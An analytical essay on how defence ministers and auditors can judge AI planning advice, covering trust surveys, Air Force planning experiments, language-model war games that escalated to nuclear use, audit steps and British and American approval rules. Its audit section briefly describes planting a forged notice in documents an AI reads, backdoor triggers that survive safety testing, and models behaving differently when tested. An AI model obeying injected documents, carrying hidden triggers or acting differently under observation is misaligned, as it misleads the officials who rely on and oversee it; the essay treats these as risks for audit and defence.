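In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed a more senior group, officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Most were between 36 and 55 years old, and the armed forces choose their generals and admirals from such officers. Lushenko asked them to imagine a large war in which the Army adopts a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. He varied nine features of the technology at random, and the officers rated their trust in each version. On his scale, 0 is strong distrust, 0.5 is neutral, and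 1 is strong trust.

Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine operated alone. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 at the highest number of deaths. Officers also trusted the technology more when national or international rules governed it. Its use by China or an ally made no clear difference.

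These answers suggest that senior officers care about precision, human control and law, and do not trust or distrust AI as a whole. Lushenko presents the answers as evidence about strategic-level decisions, but the survey does not support that use. The officers rated descriptions of a military technology, and none of them received advice about whether to start, widen or end a war. When they gave their ratings, they also knew how many civilians had died, which a minister cannot know when approving a plan. Lushenko accepts that the survey did not reproduce the stress of a crisis, and suggests that other researchers could rewrite it to cover deterrence or the ending of a war.

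Officers' trust in AI is also a poor guide to what they will do. An earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023), warned that officers can approve the use of AI they do not trust. They may do so because superiors have ordered its adoption or no alternative is ready. A minister who sees a senior officer's signature on an AI-assisted plan should therefore ask whether that officer believes the analysis.

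### When people trust too much, and when too little

These findings are compatible, because the same person can trust a system too much in one situation and too little in another. Trust depends partly on how often users see the system fail. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Improving a system can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. By contrast, Lushenko cites research in which high initial trust in AI declined after errors and poor performance.

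Ministers approve large deployments too rarely to learn from a system's failures. Their trust in the system is more likely to depend on its reputation, colleagues' confidence in it, or a news story about an unrelated chatbot.

Expertise also matters, but subject expertise and knowledge of AI help in different ways. An officer who has loaded ships can spot an impossible sailing time without knowing anything about machine learning, and an AI specialist who knows little about ports can tell that a classifier's training data is out of date. The 16 British officials needed both kinds of knowledge in the same discussion, and they considered the technical expert in the room essential.

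Time pressure probably encourages people to accept advice when checking it is slow, but these studies provide little direct evidence of this. The cadets had seconds and the British officials had a long discussion, but the groups differed in too many other ways to attribute their different responses to time. Pressure can also make people reject good advice, as Kahn and colleagues' account of the Vincennes illustrates.

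High stakes made the Israeli participants more wary, and perhaps the British officials too, but this is only partly reassuring. Suppose a planning system issues ten warnings and eight are correct. A minister who dismisses all ten looks more independent than one who accepts them all, but neither has separated the good warnings from the bad, and the first ignores eight real dangers while the second acts on two false alarms.

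### What nobody has tested on ministers

None of these studies tested serving ministers. Hughes and colleagues include the Defence Secretary and the Prime Minister in their definition of strategic decision-makers, but the people in their exercise were officials. Their closest evidence about a minister is an anecdote from Britain's Covid-19 inquiry, which heard that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, struggled to understand the terms, statistics and charts that scientists gave him. Ministers also have different incentives from officials, because they answer in public for both a failed operation and a missed warning.

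The technology has also changed. The British exercise took place in January 2024 and used an imaginary classifier, and the cadets' adviser only labelled aircraft. Neither group had to judge a plan that a language model had written in fluent staff prose, with reasons for every choice. The British officials were uneasy partly because nobody could interpret the models. A language model that gives reasons on request might remove that unease even when the reasons are false. Wood and colleagues' warning about lumping different kinds of AI together applies here too, since a person who spots a mislabelled aircraft may still miss a bad assumption in a well-written plan.

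The participants in all of these studies knew that the advice or the technology involved AI, but a minister may not. Most of the people Hughes and colleagues consulted thought that a final assessment usually needed to say only that AI had contributed, because the analyst remains responsible for the judgement. They did not want every minor use labelled, and one interviewee worried that details about a tool could lead readers to give it too much weight. Such limited disclosure is reasonable when software has only translated a cable. But if software has supplied the assumption the plan depends on, a minister who doesn't know that will take it for an official's judgement and have no reason to ask for the extra assurance that the British officials demanded.

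A ministry could test how its own minister responds to AI advice without waiting for academic research. In a planning exercise, officials could give the minister and the private office two AI-assisted papers, one containing a false assumption that a phone call would expose. They could repeat the test with the AI label removed, with the technical expert absent, and with one hour instead of a day. Officials should record both whether the minister caught the error and whether the minister rejected the sound paper.

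## What can tests and audits show about an AI planning system?

Unlike a minister, a planning system can be tested hundreds of times. Tests published so far mostly measure how fast software drafts workable tactical plans and how readily language models escalate conflicts when they play national leaders. Neither kind of test comes close to reproducing advice on a real deployment, so a ministry would also have to audit its own system.

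### Planning staff against software

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams, most of them from companies, built planning tools, and the Air Force compared the tools' speed and accuracy with those of military staff. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives most of the figures for the first two experiments. The figures for the third come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article by the Air Force's own public affairs staff.

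| Experiment | Military staff | AI tools | Quality of the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Baseline | About 7 times faster | No more mistakes than staff |
| DASH 2 | 3 courses of action in about 16 minutes | 10 in about 8 seconds | Officially "on par" with staff; a general said some would not work |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | Judged workable: 97% for the best tool, 48% for staff |

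DASH 2 tested the narrow task of choosing the best available weapon to destroy an already identified target. General Robert Claude said the errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather, and he wanted people to keep checking the plans. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Even if 97 per cent of 6,000 solutions were workable, staff would have to find the 180 that were not.

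DASH 3 compared the best of several tools with typical human performance, which favours the software. If seven equally good tools each attempt 20 problems, with an 85 per cent chance of producing a workable plan for each one, there is about a 74 per cent chance that at least one tool will score 95 per cent or better by luck. The winning tool in DASH 3 may well have been the best, but the Air Force would need to run it again on new problems to find out.

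The Air Force also judged the plans itself. The published accounts leave out who the judges were, how they defined a workable plan, and whether they knew which plans came from software.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, listed other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave staff unfamiliar problems and put them under time pressure. One participant, with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. People and software both received about 20 pages of background, but the developers of the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance so that their software could use it. The experiments used unclassified data that approximated real data. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Drafting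 courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can execute.

DASH 3 is decent evidence that software can use a large amount of new information under pressure when people forget half of it, but much weaker evidence that software would beat experienced planners at work they know. The judges also took the commander's aim as given. In the sea deployment, three plans that all used the same port could each have counted as workable, leaving the minister with no real alternative.

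### The first war games with language models

Other researchers have made language models play national leaders. The first studies used models that are now several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in simulations of a 14-day crisis involving eight invented countries, with one model playing all eight in each simulation. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, each with an escalation score between −2 and 60. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and it was the only model that had not been trained to give answers that people rate highly.

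Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a US–China crisis scenario that had no nuclear options. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and varied with changes to the scenario. Shrivastava and colleagues tested models for consistency and found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running the same prompt again, changed the models' decisions.

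Elbaum and Panter doubt that such results justify restricting language models in national security. They rebuilt part of Rivera's game around one small model, Mistral-7B, and changed two things that any user could change. The first was temperature, which controls how random the output is. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cut the average escalation score by 38 per cent. The second was an instruction of fewer than 50 words in the prompt, telling the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted. This cut the score by 57 per cent, and the model stopped choosing nuclear actions.

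Elbaum and Panter are right that a model's behaviour with default settings is a poor guide to how a carefully configured system will behave. But if one sentence in the prompt can halve a system's aggression, another could presumably increase it, so the prompt needs as much scrutiny as the scoring rule. A lower escalation score also doesn't mean that the advice is better. They acknowledge that their game did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives. A model that never recommended force would have an excellent escalation score but be little use to a government whose ally was under attack.

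### What the reported 95 per cent counts

The best-known recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 games between two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

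News reports often quoted a figure of 95 per cent, or 20 games out of 21, which Payne uses for two different findings. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, in 95 per cent of games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for military targets in the area of fighting, in the same percentage of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports the first finding in its headline and quotes Payne on the second. Neither finding means that a model recommends a nuclear strike 95 per cent of the time.

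If we count by player instead of by game, tactical use was less common: Claude crossed that line in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Counting whole games also gives each model many chances to cross it. The average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two players made about 32 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, the proportion of games with at least one attack would be

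1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48

All-out nuclear war was rare. Models reached it three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme move. The game escalated both moves because it sometimes replaced nuclear-level moves with more extreme ones to represent accidents.

The rules also favoured escalation. After each turn, territory usually shifted towards the side that had taken the more forceful action, and a side that gained enough territory won. This makes it less remarkable than Payne suggests that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on offer, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

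The finding most relevant to a ministry is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadline games also had different storylines, so Payne cannot be sure that the deadline alone made the difference, and he accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports that the study had not been peer reviewed. The result is still a good reason to test any planning system both with and without deadlines, since real crises tend to have them.

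### Asking the same question five times

A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), found far less nuclear use. The team comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, the company with the Thunderforge contract. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and varying the country and wording turned these into 9,514 prompts. Each of eight models answered every prompt five times, choosing from fixed options that appeared in a new random order each time.

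In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. No model chose to use them more than 1.9 per cent of the time. Both this study and Payne's tested GPT-5.2, so differences between models cannot fully explain the gap in results. Jensen's team asked single questions, with no opponent to beat and no territory to win. The rate at which AI models choose to use nuclear weapons therefore depends heavily on the design of the test, and a minister who hears such a figure should ask what goal the test set for the model.

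The consistency results are more useful, because they can show that a model's answers vary even when nobody knows which answer is right. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. For three models, the nuclear rate rose when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since countries face different dangers, but Jensen and colleagues say that their design cannot show whether they are. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which they cite, found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

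None of these studies reproduces the way advice reaches a minister. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", and that he is concerned about models that advise human strategists. But in his simulations the models played the leader. In a ministry, a planner would write the prompt and edit the answer or perhaps discard it, and lawyers and senior officers would read anything the planner kept. Those people might remove an aggressive option, or they might let a mildly slanted one through because it read well. A war game without them cannot show which is more likely. It also lacks the ministry's secret data and its instructions to the software.

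### How an audit would proceed

Auditors examine one system, using the ministry's data, prompts and staff. They should be people who neither built the system nor run it. They start with the checks that take the least work, because the results show what the later checks need to cover.

The auditors first define the system's permitted uses. For the sea deployment, they might write that the system may estimate sailing times and draft courses of action, but may not estimate the neighbour's intentions or issue tasks. CSET warns that flexible systems without well-defined uses can confuse operators and lead to misuse. By comparing the list with what staff actually ask the system to do, auditors can find uses that nobody has tested, such as a cargo scheduler now being used to estimate political risk.

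Next they inspect the data and the assumptions, including those built into the scoring rule. They record where each item came from, how old it is and what is missing. They might find that the depth recorded for the second harbour comes from a survey made before the harbour silted up, or that a forecast of the neighbour's behaviour rests on three past crises. Before anyone runs a trial, this step can show that a confident conclusion is based on very little evidence, though it cannot show how the model uses the data.

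The third step is to replay past exercises. The auditors give the system only what the planners knew at the time, then compare its plan with the problems that emerged. If an exercise failed because heavy vehicles could not cross a bridge near the port, they can check whether the system flags the bridge. Exercises that nobody has written about publicly are best, because a language model may have been trained on accounts of famous ones and could repeat the lesson without working it out. A replay can reveal mistakes that the ministry already knows how to recognise, but it is less useful for finding mistakes that no exercise has produced.

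Then the auditors vary one assumption at a time. They might change the port's opening from two days to seven and see whether the deep-water port still ranks first. They should also change things that ought to make no difference, such as the order in which the options appear, and check whether the ranking stays the same.

Before changing any assumption, auditors have to ask the system the same question several times. Suppose it puts the deep-water port first in 80 per cent of runs and the second harbour first in the rest, whatever the assumptions are. Two single runs will then disagree 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). An auditor who compared one run before a change with one run after it could easily mistake this random variation for an effect of the change. Changing one assumption at a time can also miss assumptions that do harm only in combination, such as a late port opening together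 with a shortage of rail wagons. Testing ten assumptions with two possible values each takes 11 runs if auditors change them one at a time, and 1,024 if they try every combination. In practice they would test the combinations that experienced planners worry about.

In the fifth step, a separate team of planners writes a plan from the same guidance without seeing the system's output, and judges compare the two plans without knowing which is which. The comparison may reveal a course of action that either the system or the people missed. The people may also do worse, as they did in DASH 3. Since either plan could be wrong, auditors can use the differences to decide what to examine, but not to decide which plan is right. The human team should include experienced staff working on a familiar kind of operation, so that the system is compared with the ministry's best planning.

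### Attacks, logs and daily use

The auditors then attack the system as an adversary would. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe several methods in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on the American armed forces. An enemy could corrupt the data a model learns from, feed it false sensor readings during an operation, or tamper with it so that it behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. In the sea deployment, an auditor might add a forged notice to the documents the system reads, saying that the second harbour has closed. If the harbour then disappears from every course of action and nobody asks why, the audit has found a weakness in both the software and the staff.

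A successful attack proves that a system has a weakness, but a failed attack does much less to prove that it has none. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research suggesting that hidden triggers can survive standard safety measures, including deliberate attacks by testers. More generally, a model may behave differently in testing than in use.

The seventh step is to check the logs and versions. The auditors choose an old recommendation and try to rebuild it from the recorded prompt, documents, settings, model version and later staff edits. If they cannot, an inquiry would not be able to either. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to keep readable records of a model's reasoning. These would help auditors find a step that looks wrong, but they are not proof of how the model reached its answer. Earlier test results apply only to the version tested, so after a supplier's update the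 auditors need to repeat at least the trials most likely to expose a change.

The last step, monitoring, continues for as long as the system is in use. CSET recommends regularly recertifying the units that use such systems and designating an officer in each unit to record software flaws and user mistakes, much as the armed forces already report accidents. Over several months, these records can show that a forecast is becoming less accurate or that staff accept every recommendation. The records include only the errors that somebody notices, so the officer should also closely check a random sample of routine outputs.

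Tests and audits take time and skilled people. A War on the Rocks article criticises a Pentagon requirement to deploy new models within 30 days, because it leaves less time for evaluation. The article adds that on 1 May the department increased the number of companies with frontier models authorised for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in testing staff and facilities. Accreditation, or any other approval a ministry's rules require, gives little assurance if the people who grant it had no time to do these checks.

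### How many trials without a failure are enough?

An AI planning system that fails seriously in one case out of a hundred has about a 55% chance of getting through 60 independent trials without a serious failure (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). A minister therefore cannot conclude that a system is safe just because auditors saw no serious failure in 60 trials.

To work out what 60 clean trials do rule out, let *p* be the chance of a serious failure in each trial. The chance of seeing none in 60 is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The usual convention, 95 per cent confidence, is to find the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

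(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.049

The auditors can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 5 per cent. This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower. When no trial fails, dividing three by the number of trials gives the approximate limit. A limit of 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 trials, and a limit of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. If one trial fails, the auditors need roughly 475 trials in total to keep the limit at 1 per cent.

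Completing three hundred trials within a 30-day deadline would mean ten a day. Software can run the trials much faster than that, but a qualified person usually has to judge whether a plan contains a serious failure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which is easy to get wrong. If the auditors run 12 scenarios five times each, they have 60 results. But a system that misreads a scenario once may misread it every time. In the worst case, the five runs of each scenario always agree, so the auditors have in effect only 12 trials and the limit rises from 5 per cent to about 22 per cent. Jensen and colleagues guard against this in their statistics by treating each scenario as one unit, so their 380,560 answers count as evidence from 151 scenarios.

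Real crises are not independent of one another. One flawed model could put the same mistake into plans for three different regions on the same day. An adversary that finds a weakness will also try to use it again by steering the next crisis towards it. A system that fails 1 per cent of randomly chosen tests could therefore fail much more often against an adversary that can bring about the cases it gets wrong.

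Crises also differ from one another. The 300 trials might all involve ports, weather and enemies that the ministry had thought of. If the next deployment is to an ally whose government has just fallen, the auditors' figure comes from a different kind of problem. A test record, like an AI system, is least reliable in settings unlike those it came from. Auditors should report the limit together with the range of situations they tested, such as "below 5 per cent for reinforcement by sea to a cooperative host", so that a minister can use it.

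### When nobody can prove the advice wrong

*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) argues that even a perfect test record would not settle whether an AI system's advice on going to war is right. It compares AI with cryptography. A navy knows what it wants from encryption, and if the enemy reads a message and acts on it, the encryption has failed. A government that asks software about going to war may be unable to specify what it wants beyond the right advice, and it cannot find out afterwards what would have happened if it had decided differently. The paper's example is a pre-emptive strike based on an AI system's interpretation of enemy troop movements. After the strike, nobody can observe whether those troops would have attacked.

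They add that there are even fewer past cases to learn from for the decision to start a war than for the decisions that follow it. Commanders make many decisions to use force during a war, but there is only one decision to start it, and each war typically involves a new enemy.

The argument is strong, but it slightly overstates the contrast with cryptography, because an organisation can miss a provable failure if it does not look for one. Müller and colleagues describe how American codebreakers uncovered Japan's plans for Midway in 1942 and, a year later, decrypted the travel plans of Admiral Yamamoto, whose aircraft American forces then shot down. The Japanese navy could in principle have discovered that its codes had failed, but it kept relying on them.

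Müller and colleagues want ministries to pay more attention to the people they call integrators, the project managers, engineers, lawyers and specialists in human behaviour who fit an AI system into an existing organisation. Integrators explain what a decision involves to developers, who may know little about war or politics. They also explain what the system's outputs mean to users such as ministers and generals, who may know little about software. Ministries can easily forget that they need integrators, because people who do this job well go unnoticed.

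The article cites a 2025 case as an example of what happens without integrators. American officials discussed an imminent attack on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a public messaging app. One official's phone had stored a journalist's number under the wrong name, so the journalist joined the chat and followed the discussion. The encryption worked, but someone whose job was to ask how officials would use the app on ordinary phones would probably have spotted the danger.

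Müller and colleagues want integrators involved before anyone builds the model, but they recognise that integrators may keep quiet because a minister or general can overrule them, or dismiss them if they are outside consultants. There are also too few senior users for ordinary product testing, and they change with each new government. A minister could make it easier for integrators to speak up by giving them a way to report concerns without going through the programme's sponsor. Integrators should not carry out the audit, because they would be examining their own work.

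Auditors can still check a good deal of the advice in the example of the pre-emptive strike. The system may have counted 300 vehicles near the border, and another satellite or an analyst can confirm or correct that count. Auditors can also check whether the aircraft have enough fuel to return and whether the plan stays within the limits that the minister set. They can test the system's consistency by repeating the question or changing the country named in the prompt. If it classifies the same movements as an exercise when the country is friendly, or gives a different answer when asked again, its judgement deserves little weight. Finally, auditors can examine the process, including whether anyone looked for a peaceful explanation and whether the minister heard from the analysts who disagreed.

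Tests can also score the smaller forecasts in a plan, because many of those concern events that happen often. Suppose a system gives each of 200 routine transport voyages an 80 per cent chance of arriving on schedule. About 160 should do so. If only 120 arrive on time, the system is badly overconfident, and officials can correct its estimates before a crisis. A good record on ships would not show that the system can predict a neighbouring country's intentions, so officials should keep separate scores for each kind of forecast.

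The Iraq war illustrates how much this leaves out. Inspectors later established that the stockpiles did not exist, and the Butler inquiry reconstructed how officials had handled the intelligence, but neither could determine what Saddam Hussein would have done if there had been no invasion.

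## What do defence ministries' own rules require, and when does a minister decide?

Under Britain's published rules, officials normally decide whether a headquarters may use an AI planning system. Ministers approve only some of the riskiest uses, and they approve major military plans through a separate process. American rules concentrate on weapons, while Japan and NATO have set out principles without saying which decisions belong to a minister.

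### What JSP 936 covers

The British rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936. As a Joint Service Publication, it is internal policy for the whole ministry. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended practice. Pollard (2025), in *Defence*, told Parliament that the policy requires every use of AI to address specific safety, ethical and legal considerations.

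JSP 936 covers AI planning systems, because it lists software that develops courses of action, allocates tasks or plans logistics. It excludes common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot, but only when their output carries little risk. Using an office assistant to tidy the minutes of a meeting is therefore outside the rules, but using it to summarise intelligence for a minister's paper could fall within them, so somebody has to recognise when the rules apply. In April 2026 Pollard said that officials may use approved AI tools to help draft policy and legislation, and that officials remain responsible for approving the result.

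JSP 936 requires a label on any document or image produced using an AI system it covers. Its foreword carries such a label. For high-risk products, details of how the AI was built, used and tested should be available to the person who owns the risk of the decision. Staff should also identify other sources of the same information, and a subject expert should check output that supports an important or risky decision. Only the label is compulsory, so staff could comply by telling the minister that AI was used without saying where. The label can also be lost when somebody copies a ship count made by software from one report into another.

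JSP 936 accepts that nobody may be able to explain how a machine-learning system reached a particular decision. The ministry relies on tests of the system's overall performance. This can work for software that sorts thousands of satellite images, but it helps much less with a campaign plan, because a minister has to give Parliament reasons for a single decision.

### Five ratings and who approves each one

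A project team must assess the ethical risk of an AI system at the start, and again whenever a material change alters that risk. The ministry's ethical principles include reliability and clear human responsibility, so a system that gives bad planning advice can count as an ethical risk even if it treats nobody unfairly. The team gives each use of AI one of five ratings based on the risk's impact and likelihood, and the rating determines who approves that use.

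| Rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | Second permanent secretary (2PUS), "or Ministers by exception" |
| Major | Defence-wide bodies, such as the committees that approve military requirements and investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation concerned, such as the Army, which can delegate further |

JSP 936 does not define "by exception". It leaves the framework for assessing risk to its second part, which is not publicly available, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a set of cards on military AI ethics. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what distinguishes a major risk from a severe one.

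Approval depends on the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if safeguards are "in place and working as intended". This is sensible because if approval depended on the risk before safeguards, a team would gain nothing from adding them, and senior people would spend their time on dangerous-sounding systems that were already well controlled. But the method assumes that the safeguards work, and for planning software the main safeguard is usually a person who checks the output.

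Consider a hypothetical tool that drafts and ranks courses of action for moving forces by sea. The ratings in this table are only illustrations.

| How the headquarters uses the tool | Before safeguards | After safeguards | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| It drafts options, and planners check each one | Severe | Moderate | The headquarters' parent organisation |
| The same, but an exercise shows that planners accept nearly every ranking | Severe | Severe | Second permanent secretary, or a minister by exception |
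| It reassigns ships during the deployment, within fixed limits | Critical | Major | A defence-wide committee |

The software in the first two rows is identical. Suppose 5 of every 100 rankings are dangerously wrong. If planners catch four of the five, one gets through, but if they catch only one, four get through. Whether the decision on the tool goes to the top of the ministry or stays with the command that wants it therefore depends on an estimate of how well people check the machine. The experiments on automation bias are a reason to measure how well they do so in an exercise before anyone relies on that estimate.

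The third row is odd because software that runs part of a plan goes to a lower level for approval than software that only gives advice. This could be correct, since a limit built into the software may be more reliable than a tired planner's attention, but many ministers would be surprised that they weren't consulted.

Particularly novel or contentious uses must also go to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's AI policy team. The first British tool for drafting campaign plans might well qualify, in which case policy officials would learn of it but a minister might not.

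These approvals all cover a use of AI, not the individual plans it produces. A tool approved in January could draft 200 plans by December without another ethical assessment, unless its purpose or risk changed materially. If one of those plans is the sea deployment, it reaches the minister through the ordinary process for approving operations. Someone other than the minister will have accepted the tool's scoring rule months before anyone knew the deployment had to avoid alarming a neighbour.

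### Senior officers, annual statements and the duty to halt

Each of the Ministry of Defence's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The ministry's first report on how the system is working, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), names 17 organisations that have done so, including the Army and the Oil and Pipeline Agency. The Permanent Joint Headquarters, where the new taskforce is to introduce AI planning tools, is not listed separately, though a larger organisation may cover it.

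These officers have less control than their title suggests. They make sure their organisation has suitable processes, training and ways to escalate problems, but they do not build, test or certify AI systems and are not responsible for putting them into operation. A minister who wants to know whether a planning tool is reliable should therefore ask the senior officer who tested it, then speak to those people.

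The board of each organisation must also send the second permanent secretary an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. JSP 936 describes the senior leaders' reviews of ethical risk as a way to assure ministers, and through them Parliament, that the ministry uses AI safely. Ministers therefore normally receive assurance about AI systems rather than approve them.

The strongest provision requires staff to stop developing or using the system if serious harm is occurring or imminent, or a catastrophic risk is present, until they can manage the risk. It also requires them to withdraw an operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds, pending a review "at the appropriate level". The withdrawal rule suits planning software better, because an undetected bias towards speed in the software's rankings may cause no visible harm until a deployment goes wrong.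 But the rule works only if somebody has defined the bounds beforehand, for instance by stating that no course of action may send warships within 20 miles of the neighbour's coast.

JSP 936 does not name the person who must order the halt. It may be safer to let several people do it, but in a crisis each could assume that the decision belonged to someone more senior. JSP 936 also calls for training staff to fall back on other ways of working. Without that training, a headquarters might keep using a faulty system because nobody could finish the plan by hand.

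### The missing second permanent secretary

Paul Lincoln, the second permanent secretary and the official at the top of the approval table, left at the end of March 2025, according to *MoD second perm sec departs as department 'streamlines' leadership* (Markson, 2025). Days later, the Defence Secretary confirmed a new structure in which four directors general report to the permanent secretary. Markson's account of it includes no second permanent secretary.

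The gap is visible in the minutes of the ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts and officials. In February 2025, the second permanent secretary welcomed members to the meeting (Ministry of Defence, *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025*, 2025). By December, the chief scientific adviser was standing in for a director general, and the ministry had yet to confirm a permanent chair (Ministry of Defence, *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, 2025). *Laying the Groundwork* refers to sign-off at "very senior levels (including ministerial)" without naming an office. The permanent secretary or a director general may well have taken over the approvals. But a team with a critical-risk system needs to know who must sign it off, and the published table lists a post that seems to no longer exist.

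The Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI strategy helps explain how this could go unnoticed. It said there was "no single overall owner for AI in Defence" and gave every part of the organisation a role. That suits a technology with hundreds of uses, but it leaves a minister with no obvious official to hold responsible for all of them.

*Laying the Groundwork* describes the new system as being at a "formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and most had a good understanding of the AI they used. All reported that their biggest difficulty was finding enough qualified people. The ministry states that organisations manage risks "at the lowest appropriate level" and that ministerial sign-off "may be required" for novel, risky or contentious uses. These findings are self-reported. The report doesn't give figures for how many uses received each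 rating, reached a minister or were halted, so readers cannot tell whether the top row of the table has ever applied.

JSP 936 describes its requirements as an "ideal end state" and tells organisations that cannot yet meet them to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. In 2026, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of practical difficulty, including the handling of evidence and the interaction between people and AI, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* (2026), an automated summary of their paper.

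The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. It appears not to have published a revised version by late that month. A handbook for AI practitioners, summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, still links its advice to the sections of the existing text.

In December 2025 the ethics panel discussed a refresh, and some of its suggestions apply directly to planning. Members warned that AI could reduce people's opportunities to influence a system's output, and called for ways "for the human to disagree with the machine". They also pointed out that decision support used long before a targeting decision can have an "invisible" influence on it, and suggested that future doctrine should trace how several systems had informed many small actions. A revision along those lines would help a minister more than another statement of principles, because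 it could show which parts of a plan the software had influenced.

Since then, the political pressure has been to move faster. The Ministry of Defence's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* announced a memo in June 2026 in which the Defence Secretary told the whole department to treat AI more urgently, speed up decisions and remove barriers to "safe and responsible adoption". Staff could read the memo as support for JSP 936 or as an instruction to complete its requirements more quickly.

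### American rules

The best-known American rule, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Cove gives the British equivalent as "appropriate human oversight", but JSP 936 repeatedly uses "context-appropriate human involvement".

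Some autonomous weapons need a senior review before formal development and another before the armed forces field them. Under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs conduct these reviews, and the Deputy Secretary can waive them when the military need is urgent. So even for weapons, officials below the Secretary of Defense normally give approval.

A system like Thunderforge falls outside the directive as long as it only drafts and compares plans. The Secretary's formal control over an AI-assisted contingency plan comes from the 2020 review process, in which the Secretary examines a plan's aim, assumptions and risks. That process applies whether a person or a machine wrote the first draft. Because it involves the Secretary before the planners have finished, it gives an American Secretary more control in that respect than JSP 936 gives a British minister. But the Secretary does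 not learn from it how a model ranked the options.

The Biden administration's national security framework of October 2024 covered AI in defence and intelligence agencies generally, not only in weapons. It prohibited some uses and required risk assessments, testing and human oversight for high-impact ones. It is uncertain whether the framework is still in force, because in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had led to it and ordered a review of policies made under that order.

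Pete Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 emphasised speed. It set the 30-day target for deploying new models and allowed officials to waive requirements that are not in statute. CNAS supports the focus on speed and argues that slow purchasing and resistance to change hold back military AI more than ethics policies do. But it adds that assurance "will need to catch up". Most American rules on human review are internal policy, so a Secretary can change them. Changing them is itself an exercise of ministerial authority, but it can leave the next Secretary with less information about the tools behind a plan.

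Congress can make a duty harder to remove by putting it in law. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the department to set up a team to assess AI models and develop a common framework for doing so. The team's work could improve the evidence behind an approval, but the requirement does not establish who should give that approval.

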